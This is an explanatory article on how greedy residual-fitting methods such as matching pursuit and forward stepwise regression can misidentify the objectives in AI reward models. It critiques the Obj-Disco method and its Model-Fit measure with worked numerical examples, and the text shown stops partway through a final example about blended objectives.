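# How greedy residual fitting can misidentify the objectives in a reward model

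## How a reward is broken down into named objectives, one at a time

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and a response and returns a single score estimating how good the response is. Developers of AI assistants use reinforcement learning to adjust a language model until it writes responses that score higher. The score comes without an explanation, so some interpretability methods try to supply one by restating it as a short weighted list of plain-language objectives, such as "gives specific advice" or "keeps the answer short". A common way to build the list is greedy residual fitting, which adds one objective at a time, always choosing the one that best explains the part of the score that the earlier ones don't, without revising earlier choices. The procedure is much older than reward models, and statisticians and engineers have known for decades that it can choose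 the wrong items when the candidates overlap.

### Reward models and preference data

Developers usually make a reward model by giving a language model a scalar head, a final layer with one output. The training data are mostly triples of a prompt, a response that a labeller preferred and one that the labeller rejected (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). People find it easier to compare two responses than to grade one on a scale.

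The Bradley–Terry model turns scores into predictions about these comparisons. Write $R(q,a)$ for the score of response $a$ to prompt $q$. The probability that a labeller prefers $a$ to $b$ is then

$$P(a \succ b \mid q) = \sigma\big(R(q,a) - R(q,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

A one-point lead in score gives a response a 73% chance of winning the comparison, and a two-point lead gives it an 88% chance. Training adjusts the network to make the observed choices as probable as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that this amounts to logistic regression on score differences. Because only differences matter, adding the same amount to the score of every response to a prompt doesn't change these probabilities. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and an analyst can subtract the average score without affecting the comparisons.

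A preference label records only which response was preferred. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out that this leaves open which dimensions of quality decided the comparison and how much each one counted, so a network trained on such labels tends to learn surface features that correlate with winning. If labellers prefer confident answers even when those answers are wrong, the reward model will learn to give confident answers higher scores, and the language model trained on that reward will learn to sound confident. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, calls the reward model "the most safety-critical component of the alignment pipeline" for this reason.

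Developers can test for faults they already suspect, such as rewarding long answers. In *Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives*, Chen, Koyejo and Guestrin (2026) argue that a fixed checklist misses incentives nobody thought to include, and their method, Obj-Disco, proposes objectives from scratch. A short list of weighted objectives is appealing because a person can read it and object to what is on it, which is also why it matters whether the objectives are named correctly.

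### The score as a regression problem

An objective here is a plain-language description of a quality of a response, together with a function that scores responses on that quality. The function is often an LLM judge, a language model prompted to grade responses against the description.

Take $n$ responses and collect their reward scores in a vector $y$. Suppose there are $p$ objectives to choose from, the candidate set. The scores of the $n$ responses on objective $j$ form a column $x_j$, and the columns side by side form an $n \times p$ matrix $X$. The aim is to find weights $w$ such that

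$$y \approx Xw = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_px_p,$$

with nearly all the weights equal to zero. The few objectives with nonzero weights make up the list. If the reward really is a sum of this kind, the objectives in it form the true list, which statisticians call the support. Engineers who work on signals call the candidate set a dictionary and its members atoms.

Before fitting, the analyst subtracts the mean from $y$ and from every column, then divides each column by its standard deviation. The inner product $\langle u,v\rangle$ is the average product $\frac{1}{n}\sum_i u_iv_i$. The correlation between two variables is the average product of their deviations from the mean, divided by both standard deviations. The standardised columns have mean zero and standard deviation one, so $\langle x_j,x_k\rangle$ is the correlation between objectives $j$ and $k$. The residual $r$, the part of the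 reward that the list does not yet explain, also has mean zero but is not rescaled. If its standard deviation is $s_r$, then $\langle x_j,r\rangle = s_r \cdot \mathrm{corr}(x_j,r)$. Since $s_r$ is the same for every candidate, ranking candidates by inner product with the residual ranks them by correlation with it. *Least Angle Regression* (Efron, Hastie and colleagues, 2004) uses the same convention up to a constant factor.

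### The greedy loop

The basic procedure has five steps.

1. Set every weight to zero and the residual $r$ equal to $y$.
2. Compute $c_j = \langle x_j, r\rangle$ for each candidate.
3. Select the candidate with the largest $c_j$ in absolute value.
4. Give that candidate a weight and recompute the residual, $r = y - Xw$.
5. Stop if the list has reached its intended length or the residual is small enough. Otherwise return to step 2.

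If the selected candidate receives the weight $c_j$, the variance of the residual falls by exactly $c_j^2$, so step 3 picks whichever candidate removes the most variance on its own. *Matching pursuits with time-frequency dictionaries* (Mallat and Zhang, 1993) introduced this form of the loop, called matching pursuit, to break signals into waveforms from a redundant dictionary. Statistics already had closely related methods, and *When does OMP achieve exact recovery with continuous dictionaries?* (Elvira, Gribonval and colleagues, 2019) traces greedy procedures back to at least the 1960s.

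A small invented case shows the loop working as intended. Four responses have these reward scores and these grades from an LLM judge:

| Response | Reward | Accuracy | Brevity | Formality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 |

Centring turns the rewards into $(3, 1, -1, -3)$. Standardising turns accuracy into $(1,1,-1,-1)$, brevity into $(1,-1,1,-1)$ and formality into $(1,-1,-1,1)$. No two of these three columns are correlated. The centred reward equals twice the accuracy column plus the brevity column, so the true list is accuracy and brevity, and formality is a distractor.

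On the first pass, the inner products with the reward are 2 for accuracy, 1 for brevity and 0 for formality. The loop selects accuracy with weight 2, which leaves a residual of $(1,-1,1,-1)$ and cuts the variance from 5 to 1. On the second pass, the inner products with the residual are 1 for brevity and 0 for the other two. The loop selects brevity with weight 1, which reduces the residual to zero, and both objectives and their weights are correct.

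The reason is visible in the algebra. When the reward is an exact weighted sum of objectives, the inner product of candidate $j$ with it is

$$\langle x_j,y\rangle = w_j + \sum_{k\neq j} w_k\,\rho_{jk},$$

where $\rho_{jk}$ is the correlation between candidates $j$ and $k$. With uncorrelated candidates the sum vanishes, and each inner product reads off one weight. With correlated candidates every objective borrows credit from the others, and an objective whose own weight is zero can come out on top. The largest absolute correlation in the candidate set, its coherence, gives a rough idea of how much borrowing is possible. Tropp's exact recovery condition gives a sharper test, for a particular true list, of whether greedy selection is safe.

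### Four versions of the loop

Greedy methods differ in how they select a candidate and in what they do to the weights afterwards.

| Method | Selection | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Matching pursuit | Largest inner product with the residual | Adds that inner product to the selected weight and leaves the rest alone |
| Orthogonal matching pursuit | Largest inner product with the residual | Refits every weight on the list by least squares |
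| Forward stepwise regression | Refits the list with each candidate in turn and keeps the one with the smallest error | Keeps the winning refit |
| Forward stagewise regression | Largest inner product with the residual | Moves the selected weight by a small fixed amount |

Matching pursuit needs the least computation per step, but when two objectives are correlated, subtracting the second one's contribution disturbs the fit to the first. The algorithm must then return to the first, then to the second again. Suppose two objectives with a correlation of 0.8 make up the whole reward. After the first selection, each further step multiplies the residual's standard deviation by 0.8, so ten more steps still leave about 11% of what remained after that selection. Pati, Rezaiifar and Krishnaprasad (1993) used a similar two-vector case in *Orthogonal Matching Pursuit* to argue for refitting all the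 weights after every selection. In one of their tests, the signal combined three waveforms from a dictionary of 351. Orthogonal matching pursuit finished in three steps, while matching pursuit needed about twenty times as much computation.

Refitting corrects the weights but does not remove objectives from the list. If a wrong objective is selected and all the true ones are added later, least squares can reduce the wrong one's weight to zero. Soussen, Gribonval and colleagues (2011) discuss such delayed recoveries in *Joint k-step analysis of Orthogonal Matching Pursuit and Orthogonal Least Squares*. They always take more steps than there are true objectives, so if there are three true objectives, a user who stops after three steps will not see the correction.

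Forward stepwise regression, which signal processing knows as orthogonal least squares, goes further and refits before selecting. Hastie, Tibshirani and Tibshirani (2017), in *Extended Comparisons of Best Subset Selection, Forward Stepwise Selection, and the Lasso*, give its rule as an adjusted correlation. Let $\tilde{x}_j$ be the part of candidate $j$ that no weighted sum of the objectives already on the list can reproduce. Forward stepwise selects the candidate with the largest

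$$\frac{\lvert\langle \tilde{x}_j, r\rangle\rvert}{\lVert \tilde{x}_j\rVert},$$

where $\lVert \tilde{x}_j\rVert$ is the standard deviation of that new part. Orthogonal matching pursuit uses the numerator alone. The two can disagree sharply. Say one objective is on the list and two candidates remain. Candidate A has a correlation of 0.9 with the listed objective and an inner product of 0.3 with the residual. Candidate B is uncorrelated with the listed objective and has an inner product of 0.4. Orthogonal matching pursuit selects B. Forward stepwise divides A's 0.3 by $\sqrt{1-0.9^2}\approx 0.44$, gets 0.69, and selects A, because the little that A adds happens to be just what was missing. The division also frees forward stepwise from the scale of the columns. Orthogonal matching pursuit, by contrast, is highly sensitive to scale, as Soussen and colleagues note: without standardisation, an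 objective on which the judge spreads its grades widely would have an advantage that has nothing to do with the reward.

Forward stagewise regression slightly adjusts the weight of the candidate best correlated with the residual, then repeats the search, so the chosen candidate can change from step to step. Efron and colleagues took 6,000 such steps to fit ten predictors to data on 442 diabetes patients. They criticize forward selection because it can be "overly greedy": after adding one predictor in full, it may drop useful ones that are correlated with it. Small steps reduce this problem, and *Least angle and ℓ1 penalized regression* (2008) reports that the resulting coefficients are more stable than stepwise ones. *Forward stagewise regression and the monotone lasso* (2007) suggests that with many correlated predictors the stagewise method may even be preferable to the lasso, a regression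 that penalises the total size of the weights. However, that comparison used prediction error on simulated data, and a method can predict well using variables that are only correlated with the true predictors.

"Forward stepwise regression" refers to two different procedures. In *A First Course in Sparse Optimization*, Lu (2026) uses the term for a procedure that sets each weight once and never changes it, which is matching pursuit except that it can't select anything twice. Hastie and colleagues and Soussen and colleagues use it for a version that refits the weights.

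In the accuracy-and-brevity example, these differences disappear. *Sampling Requirements and Accelerated Schemes for Sparse Linear Regression with Orthogonal Least-Squares* (2016) notes that orthogonal matching pursuit and orthogonal least squares perform identically when the columns are orthogonal. Matching pursuit then gives the same result too, because each subtraction leaves the earlier ones intact, and forward stagewise ends within a step's width of the same weights. Even when the candidates are correlated, all four methods make the same first selection from standardised columns, so switching methods will not prevent a mistake in the first named objective.

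### Why not search for the best list directly?

Best subset selection instead tries every list of a given length and keeps the one with the smallest error. With 100 candidates, it must fit about 75 million lists of five, while forward stepwise regression builds one with 490 fits. In *Adaptive time-frequency decompositions*, Davis, Mallat and Zhang (1994) describe the search for the optimal expansion in a redundant dictionary as NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time. They offer matching pursuit as a way to compute a suboptimal expansion.

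The worst-case hardness of exact search is a weaker reason to use greedy fitting than it used to be. According to Hastie and colleagues, statisticians long thought best subset selection was practical only up to about 30 candidates, until Bertsimas, King and Mazumder showed in 2016 that modern integer-programming solvers could handle hundreds or even thousands. Hastie and colleagues then found that best subset selection and forward stepwise regression performed quite similarly in their simulations. Greedy fitting loses little accuracy when the candidate set is fixed and moderate in size and the goal is only good predictions, but an exact search is now a realistic way to check whether it has identified the right objectives.

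When objectives are written in plain language, the harder obstacle is that there is no fixed set of candidates. Any sentence that describes a response could be a candidate, and nobody can score responses against every sentence. Chen and colleagues instead have a language model propose a few candidates each round, after showing it responses to the prompts where the current list of objectives fits worst. Working one objective at a time suits this method because the residual indicates where to look next. It also makes later candidates depend on earlier selections. Even an exact search could cover only the sentences that a person or model had proposed.

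### Prediction, membership and effect

A list of objectives can be right or wrong in three separate respects.

The weighted list predicts well if it reproduces the reward on responses that were not used to fit it. The usual measure is the share of the reward's variance that the list explains.

Membership concerns whether the objectives on the list are the ones on the true list. A list can predict the reward well and still contain the wrong objectives. Suppose a reward model only counts words, and the candidate set contains "thoroughness" but not length. If thoroughness and length have a correlation of 0.9, a list containing only "thoroughness" explains 81% of the variance but names the wrong quality. A correct objective can also predict poorly on its own. In the four-response example, brevity is on the true list but alone explains only a fifth of the variance. Sometimes the data cannot determine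 membership, because, as Soussen and colleagues point out, a reward may equal two different short combinations of candidates. Ruling this out for every combination of $k$ objectives requires any $2k$ columns to be linearly independent, which fails if two descriptions receive identical scores on every response.

The effect of a listed quality is how much the reward changes when someone changes that quality in a response and nothing else. With the word-counting model, adding substance to a response without adding words would not change the score, however well "thoroughness" had predicted it before.

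Nadaf's results show that a sum of contributions can match a reward model's score exactly and still be a poor guide to what would change it. The score is exactly the sum of contributions from the model's internal components, plus a constant, so the components can be ranked by contribution with no fitting error. Nadaf ranked them this way for two openly available reward models, Skywork-Reward and ArmoRM, then swapped each component's activity between a preferred and a rejected response to see how far the score moved. Across 64 components, the rank correlation between contribution and effect averaged −0.26 for Skywork-Reward and −0.03 for ArmoRM. These averages rest on only three response pairs per model and describe network components, so I would not carry the figures over to named objectives.

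ArmoRM also illustrates why membership can lack an answer. It has 19 built-in objectives, but their weights change with the prompt, so no single weighted list describes it. An ordinary reward model has no built-in objectives. Billions of learned parameters produce its score, and there may be no short list of sentences whose weighted scores add up to it. Chen and colleagues assume only that such a list can approximate the reward. Which list of five fits best depends on the candidate set, the sample of responses and the choice of five, and finding that list answers a question about prediction, not membership. For a neural reward, only prediction and effect have definite answers. Membership has one when researchers build the reward from objectives they have chosen, because they know what a correct list would contain.

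## Obj-Disco: a greedy method tested on rewards with known objectives

Obj-Disco, which Chen and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, applies greedy residual fitting to reward models. Some of their tests are controlled: they built the reward themselves by averaging three objectives, so anyone can compare the list that the method returns with the true one. Most of their published results instead measure how much of the true reward a language model gets after training on the returned list.

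### One round of the algorithm

Obj-Disco examines a language model after training. It needs the reward scores and a series of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. The experiments used four or five checkpoints, starting with the model before reinforcement learning. The user sets the number of objectives, $k$, and each round runs as follows.

1. Sample 100 prompts. Average each prompt's squared residual over the responses from all the checkpoints, and keep the 25 prompts with the largest averages.
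2. Show these prompts, three at a time, to a proposer, a language model that reads the responses from every checkpoint in order and names two objectives that training seems to promote.
3. Have an LLM judge grade responses on each of these candidates.
4. Add each candidate to the list in turn, refit all the weights, and select the candidate that leaves the smallest error.
5. Check that the selected candidate is interpretable and follows a trend. If it passes, add it to the list. If it fails, leave the list alone and start another round.

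The list starts empty, so in the first round the residual is the reward itself, apart from any constant. Twenty-five prompts make nine batches, which yield at most 18 candidates per round. The proposer also receives the objectives already on the list and an instruction to make each new one distinct. The judge grades from 1 to 10 using a rubric and a few sample answers. If no rubric exists for a new objective, a language model writes one, so the objective's scores depend on that rubric as well as its name.

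Step 4 splits the data by time. Let $S$ be the current list and $T$ the number of checkpoints. Let $y_t$ hold the reward scores of the responses from checkpoint $t$, and let $X_{t,S}$ hold their grades on the objectives in $S$. For each candidate $j$, Obj-Disco fits weights on every checkpoint except the last:

$$w^{(j)}=\underset{w\ge 0}{\arg\min}\ \sum_{t<T}\lVert y_t-X_{t,S\cup\{j\}}\,w\rVert^2 .$$

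It then selects the candidate whose weights best predict the rewards at the last checkpoint:

$$j^*=\underset{j}{\arg\min}\ \lVert y_T-X_{T,S\cup\{j\}}\,w^{(j)}\rVert .$$

The weights cannot be negative. Chen and colleagues look for qualities that increase over training, and they point out that a decreasing quality can always be reworded as its opposite. Testing on the last checkpoint guards against candidates that fit only the early responses. A stand-in is an objective that is not on the true list but correlates with one that is. The test does not guard against stand-ins whose correlation holds throughout training.

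The two checks in step 5 are lenient. For interpretability, the candidate's scores must be within 0.15, on average, of the mean grade from two judge models, on a scale from 0 to 1. One of these judges also produced the candidate's scores. If it repeats its grades, the candidate can pass even when the two judges differ by 0.30 on average, because the mean is halfway between them. For the trend, Chen and colleagues try to predict the candidate's average score at each checkpoint with four simple curves (a straight line, a logarithm, and two curves that level off). They allow an average squared error of up to 0.12, which means a typical miss of about 0.35, or roughly a third of the scale.

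Neither check uses the reward. If a true objective is readable and rises smoothly during training, a close stand-in for it probably does the same. The checks can remove vague or erratic candidates, but the choice between a true objective and its stand-in depends on the regression in step 4.

### Forward stepwise regression under another name

Obj-Disco refits the whole list with each candidate before choosing one, which makes it closer to forward stepwise regression than to matching pursuit, the method Chen and colleagues name as their inspiration, citing Mallat and Zhang. *Nearly Optimal Bounds for Orthogonal Least Squares* (2016) analyses forward stepwise regression under the name used in signal processing, orthogonal least squares.

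The difference affects which mathematical results apply. Obj-Disco avoids matching pursuit's slow alternation between correlated objectives, but like the other greedy methods, it never removes an objective it has selected. When a refit reduces an objective's weight to zero, Chen and colleagues leave that objective out of their printed list, so a run with $k=3$ may show only two objectives.

Obj-Disco also differs from standard stepwise regression in that it forbids negative weights, selects candidates on different data from those used to fit the weights, and generates new candidates every round. Recovery theorems for stepwise regression assume a fixed candidate set and allow weights of either sign, so they don't guarantee that a full Obj-Disco run will find the correct objectives, though they can show how a single round may go wrong.

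In signal processing, stepwise selection takes more computation than orthogonal matching pursuit. Soussen and colleagues note that it solves a separate least-squares problem for every remaining candidate at each step, while orthogonal matching pursuit solves only one. With 18 candidates and a handful of weights, the extra computation is negligible. Obj-Disco uses the most computation on the judge, which grades a large set of responses for each candidate.

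### Tests with three known objectives

For the controlled tests, Chen and colleagues wrote three objectives for each of two tasks, had an LLM judge score responses on them, and used the average score as the reward.

| Task | Objectives, each with weight 1/3 |
|---|---|
| Summarizing Reddit posts | Thoroughness, clarity, family-friendly language |
| Multi-turn dialogue | Thoroughness, ethical behaviour, clarity |

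They trained two language models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, on these rewards with two common reinforcement learning algorithms, proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO). With two tasks, this made eight settings.

No existing methods addressed the problem, so Chen and colleagues built two baselines. Zero-Shot shows the proposer 25 random prompts and has it propose exactly $k$ objectives at once. Iter-Filter has the proposer generate many candidates, picks among them at random, discards those that fail the interpretability and trend checks, and repeats until it has $k$. Both use Obj-Disco's discovery prompt with small changes, and all three methods get their final weights from the same kind of regression. Unlike Obj-Disco, neither baseline chooses each objective by how much error it removes.

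The measure of success is Model-Fit. Chen and colleagues train a fresh copy of the language model on the discovered list, then divide the true reward it earns by the true reward earned by a model trained on the true reward itself:

$$\text{Model-Fit}=\frac{\text{true reward earned after training on the discovered list}}{\text{true reward earned after training on the true reward}} .$$

They report that Obj-Disco was the only method to exceed 90% consistently. Zero-Shot sometimes came close, though its results varied more from trial to trial. Zero-Shot guesses its list of objectives in one attempt, without using residuals, so if that list can train a model almost as well, a high Model-Fit does not require careful selection. Replacing the linear regression with gradient boosting or a small neural network also made little difference to Model-Fit, as did changing how many prompts the proposer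 received at once.

### What a Model-Fit of 90% can show

Model-Fit is a stricter test than error on a fixed set of responses, because training pushes the language model towards whatever the list rewards, including responses that were rare when the list was fitted. If the list contains "response length" and the true reward is for thoroughness, a model may learn to pad its answers, and Model-Fit will fall. A high score is evidence that the list and the true reward did not diverge in this way during the training the researchers ran.

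It is not evidence that the names are right, and a short calculation shows why. Reinforcement learning for language models usually includes a penalty, with some strength $\beta$, for moving away from the starting model. If training on a score $p$ reaches the best possible trade-off, the probability of each response ends up proportional to its starting probability times $e^{p/\beta}$. Suppose that, across the starting model's responses to a prompt, the list's score $p$ and the true reward $R$ follow a joint normal distribution. The average true reward then rises by

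$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(R,p)}{\beta}=\mathrm{corr}(R,p)\cdot \mathrm{sd}(R)\cdot\frac{\mathrm{sd}(p)}{\beta},$$

where $\mathrm{sd}$ is the standard deviation. The last factor, $\mathrm{sd}(p)/\beta$, determines how far the model moves from its starting point. Training on $R$ itself and moving the same distance gives the same expression with a correlation of 1. The list therefore delivers a share of the possible improvement equal to its correlation with the reward. A list of stand-ins that has a correlation of 0.9 with the reward delivers 90% of the improvement, and so does a list of true objectives that predicts equally well.

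Real training departs from this calculation, especially when it runs long enough to reach unusual responses. But the calculation also explains why Model-Fit can exceed 1. Chen and colleagues attribute this to chance or to the magnitude of the discovered objectives, and they chose not to penalize it. Larger weights increase $\mathrm{sd}(p)/\beta$, so the model moves further and may earn more true reward than the comparison model did.

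Model-Fit also depends on the starting model's reward, because it is a ratio of total rewards rather than of improvements. In an invented case, the starting model earns 0.70 and training on the true reward brings it to 0.85, so Model-Fit is already 82% before any training. Training on a list with a correlation of only 0.5 delivers half of the improvement, which brings the reward to 0.775 and Model-Fit to 91%. Chen and colleagues plot the score at each checkpoint, and the rise along each curve is more informative than the final level. The comparison with the baselines is still valid, because all the methods share a denominator.

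The ratio is even harder to interpret with learned reward models because their zero point is arbitrary. If the two rewards being compared are 1 and 2, adding 10 to every score changes Model-Fit from 1/2 to 11/12. Model-Fit measures earned reward, and a list can score above 90% with one of the three incentives missing. It therefore doesn't support the statement in the lay summary on the conference's website that the discovered explanations "captured over 90% of what the original scoring system was incentivizing".

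Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour, has a related and well-known ambiguity. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2026) calls this ambiguity fundamental and criticizes methods that return a single overconfident estimate. Obj-Disco has more information because it uses the reward scores as well as the behaviour. Model-Fit loses that advantage by reducing the comparison to one average per trained model.

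### Learned reward models and human readers

Chen and colleagues also tested Obj-Disco on three reward models whose objectives nobody had written out as a weighted list. Two were openly available. They used a DeBERTa model for dialogue and summaries, and a 3-billion-parameter Skywork model for prompts about mathematics, coding and safety. They trained the third themselves on preferences for responses that are friendly, witty and humorous, like those of a close friend. They again report more than 90% Model-Fit with both Llama and Qwen as the language model.

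The discovered lists differ considerably between reward models. On the same dialogue prompts, factual accuracy had the largest weight in the DeBERTa model's list, at 0.66. In the Skywork model's list, coherence and logical structure had a weight of 1.20, and the list also included empathy and the avoidance of harmful requests. The list for a smaller Skywork model included objectives about cautious ambiguity and safety disclaimers. Chen and colleagues conclude that a policy trained on the smaller model learns to hedge where one trained on the larger model learns to refuse. That conclusion depends on the objectives being named correctly, which Model-Fit cannot establish.

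The list of objectives also changes with the prompts. For the same DeBERTa reward model, Obj-Disco found objectives about factual accuracy and caution on dialogue prompts, concise summaries and emotional context on Reddit posts, and recommendations about flavours and ingredients on a dataset of questions from many online communities. A discovered list therefore describes how a reward model scores a particular set of responses, and a developer who moves to different prompts needs a new list.

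To test whether training on the lists reproduces the behaviour learned from the original reward, Chen and colleagues asked 16 people to compare responses. Each question showed a prompt, a reference response from a model trained on that reward, and four unlabelled responses. Three of the four came from models trained on the lists from Obj-Disco, Zero-Shot and Iter-Filter, and one came from the base model, which had no such training. The participants chose the response closest to the reference in style, tone and content.

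| Source of the response | Share of 480 choices |
|---|---|
| Trained on Obj-Disco's list | 35.6% |
| Trained on Zero-Shot's list | 27.1% |
| Base model | 20.6% |
| Trained on Iter-Filter's list | 16.7% |

Random choice would give each source 25%. Obj-Disco's lead over each alternative was statistically significant, although each person made about 30 of the choices, so the choices are not fully independent. The lead is also modest, since participants found another response closer in nearly two cases out of three. Chen and colleagues present the study as evidence that the objectives cause the model's behaviour. The study supports this for the list as a whole, because they trained a model on the list and observed the result. It doesn't isolate the effect of any one objective. It also doesn't test the objectives' names, because participants never saw them, and a model trained to be "detailed"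 could match as well as one trained to be "thorough".

### Do the names match?

The most direct evidence on naming comes from a dialogue run in which Chen and colleagues asked for five objectives, although the hidden reward had only three. They say the first three match the hidden ones very closely. However, the proposer's instructions contained three example objectives that also resemble the hidden ones.

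| Hidden objective | Example given to the proposer | Discovered objective |
|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness | Increase specificity of details in response | Enhance response completeness and detail |
| Ethical | Minimize harmful content | Minimize inappropriate or harmful suggestions |
| Clarity | Improve clarity and coherence | Improve clarity and precision in explanations |
| None | None | Strengthen empathetic engagement with users |
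| None | None | Enhance engagement through personalized follow-up questions |

The match is only weak evidence that the residual led the method to the right names, because the proposer could have produced all three by paraphrasing its examples. It is still some evidence, since regression had to choose them over other candidates. The examples also overlap with the hidden objectives in the summarization task, two of which are thoroughness and clarity. The third, family-friendly language, is close to "minimize harmful content". The baselines used much the same prompt, which may partly explain why Zero-Shot did well. A more convincing test would use hidden objectives that no one would guess, such as a preference for answers that mention a place name.

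The last two discovered objectives are not on the true list. Chen and colleagues suggest that they may be related or narrower objectives, which the method tends to find in later rounds as it tries to reduce the remaining residual. Even good paraphrases of the true objectives always leave part of the reward unexplained, because the judge's grades are noisy and its rubric for "completeness and detail" differs from the rubric for "thoroughness". Step 4 selects the best available candidate however little it improves the fit, and neither check in step 5 tests whether it improves the fit at all. If the researchers had not known the hidden reward, they would have had no obvious reason to trust the third objective more than the fourth.

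A second user study tested whether people could connect a name to the behaviour it describes. Twenty participants saw four examples of responses changing over training and picked the matching objective from four options. They chose the discovered name 39.9% of the time when Obj-Disco had selected the examples and 25.5% of the time when the examples were random, against 25% for guessing. The result shows that the names have some visible connection to how the responses changed, but not whether the reward depended on that change.

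### Never proposed, or passed over

A true objective can be missing from the final list because the proposer never named it, so the regression could not select it, or because the proposer named it but the regression selected another candidate instead. These two failures look the same in the final list but need different fixes.

If the proposer never named the objective, neither a better selection rule nor an exhaustive search of the candidates will find it. The remedy is to widen the candidate set, with more prompts, more proposals per batch or a different proposer. In one comparison, Chen and colleagues got better results when the proposer named two objectives per batch instead of one, which they attributed to the larger search space. When they showed the proposer only the first and last checkpoints, Model-Fit was often lower, and the objectives on a list seemed more similar to one another.

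If the proposer proposed the objective but the method did not select it, the selection step needs fixing. One can check for this failure by fitting every possible list of three objectives. Three rounds produce at most 54 candidates, and so at most 24,804 different lists. Once the judge has graded all the candidates on the same responses, fitting all the lists takes little compute. If several lists that share few objectives fit about equally well, the data are not enough to favor the one that the greedy search returned.

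Step 5 can also make Obj-Disco pass over a good candidate. If the selected candidate fails a check, Obj-Disco discards the whole batch, including the runner-up, and starts a new round with a new sample of prompts. The proposer may not name the runner-up again in that round.

Chen and colleagues mention a few candidates that Obj-Disco did not select. In one experiment they applied it to supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, and treated closeness to the examples as the reward. Obj-Disco selected three objectives: mathematical accuracy (weight 0.025), step-by-step reasoning (0.00) and the suppression of harmful content (0.048). It rejected "enhance structured and coherent explanation of solutions", which they say describes a behaviour commonly expected from this kind of training. There is no true list of objectives to compare against, so nobody can say that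 the selection was wrong. Still, the method included an objective with a weight of zero and left out a plausible alternative, which a reader could not discover from the final list alone.

In a controlled test, researchers can tell the two failures apart exactly by adding the missing true objective to each round's candidates and repeating the selection. If the true objective is now selected, the proposer was at fault; otherwise, the selection rule was. Reporting the results alongside Model-Fit would show how much of the method's error comes from each source.

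### How an early choice steers the search

A bad first choice in Obj-Disco changes the later candidates as well as the residual, unlike in ordinary stepwise regression, where the candidates are fixed. This happens because the residual determines which prompts the proposer reads next.

Suppose, for example, that the reward is $R = 2T + E$, where $T$ is thoroughness and $E$ is ethical behaviour, both standardized and uncorrelated. The reward has variance 5. If the first round selects thoroughness, the residual is $E$, which has variance 1. The largest residuals then occur on prompts where responses were unusually ethical or unethical, so a proposer that reads those prompts has a good chance of naming ethics.

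Now suppose the proposer does not think of thoroughness in the first round but does suggest "detail", $D = 0.8T + 0.6N$. Here $N$ is padding, detail that adds nothing to completeness, and it is uncorrelated with both true objectives. Detail wins with a weight of 1.6, which leaves the residual

$$R-1.6D = 0.72\,T-0.96\,N+E .$$

Its variance is 2.44, of which ethics contributes 1. The other 1.44, or 59%, comes from the mismatch between detail and thoroughness. In many of the next round's 25 prompts, a response will have been long-winded or a brief response will have covered everything. The proposer is likely to detect padding there and may suggest "avoids padding", which is $-N$.

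That candidate has no correlation with the reward on its own, but combined with detail it reproduces thoroughness exactly, since $2T = 2.5D + 1.5(-N)$. Adding it removes 1.44 from the residual variance, while adding ethics would remove only 1, so Obj-Disco selects "avoids padding" if both are candidates. With $k=2$, the final list is "detail" and "avoids padding", which explains 80% of the variance but contains neither true objective. If the first round had selected thoroughness, two rounds would have found the true list.

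The second round could still correct the mistake if the proposer named thoroughness. Adding it would remove the same 1.44, and the refit would reduce the weight of detail to zero. But the instructions make this less likely, because the proposer is given a list that already includes detail and has to suggest something distinct, and thoroughness sounds like a repetition. The rule that keeps duplicates off the list also makes a nearly correct objective hard to replace.

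How often this happens in practice is unknown. But in an audit of a helpfulness reward model, directing the proposer to large residuals found harmful incentives more often than random sampling did. Mixing high-residual and random prompts would keep part of that benefit and make later candidates depend less on the first choice.

### Choosing the number of objectives

Users have to set $k$ without knowing how many objectives the reward contains. Chen and colleagues recommend adding objectives one at a time while tracking the error on held-out data, much as analysts choose the number of components in principal component analysis, which summarizes many variables with a few. They suggest stopping when a new objective reduces the error by less than a chosen threshold, or when it means nearly the same thing as an earlier one.

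The error rule might well have ended the five-objective run after three. But it relies on improvements shrinking from round to round, and they may not when candidates are correlated. Obj-Disco measures error as the square root of the mean squared residual. In the example above, that error starts at 2.24 and falls to 1.56 with "detail", to 1.00 with "avoids padding" and to 0 with ethics, so the last improvement is the largest. A user who required an improvement of at least 0.6 in each round would stop after "detail" and never reach ethics.

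The redundancy rule is riskier when the first objective chosen was a proxy for the correct one. If the correct objective is "thoroughness" but "detail" is chosen first, a sensible reader will take "thoroughness" for a repetition when it appears next and stop the search. Before stopping, it is worth fitting the list with each of the two objectives separately, then with both. If the older objective's weight falls to nearly zero when the newer one is included, the newer one should replace it and the search should continue.

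## A candidate that blends two true objectives

In the example of "detail" and "thoroughness", greedy selection chose a stand-in for one true objective, but a candidate can also stand in for two. Suppose a reward model has two true objectives, informativeness and clear explanation, and the proposer suggests "informative and well explained" as a single objective. This blend may correlate with the reward better than either true objective does, because each accounts for only half of the reward. If it does, greedy selection picks the blend first.

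### The example in numbers

Let $f_1$ be informativeness and $f_2$ be clarity, both standardised and uncorrelated with each other, and let the reward be $R = f_1 + f_2$, which has variance 2. Let $g$ be the blend, with correlation $\rho$ to each. Then

$$g = \rho f_1 + \rho f_2 + \sqrt{1-2\rho^2}\;n,$$

where $n$ is some standardised quality unrelated to both, such as an enthusiastic tone. The expression under the root cannot be negative, so $\rho$ cannot exceed $1/\sqrt{2}\approx 0.71$.

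On the first pass, each true objective has an inner product of 1 with the reward, and the blend $g$ has an inner product of $2\rho$. Greedy selection therefore takes $g$ first whenever $2\rho > 1$ in all four versions of the loop.

The blend alone explains a share $2\rho^2$ of the reward's variance. Together with one true objective it explains $1/(2(1-\rho^2))$.

| List | Variance explained, $\rho=0.6$ | Variance explained, $\rho=0.7$ |
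|---|---|---|
| $f_1$ | 50% | 50% |
| $g$ | 72% | 98% |
| $g$ and $f_1$ | 78% | 98.04% |
| $f_1$ and $f_2$ | 100% | 100% |

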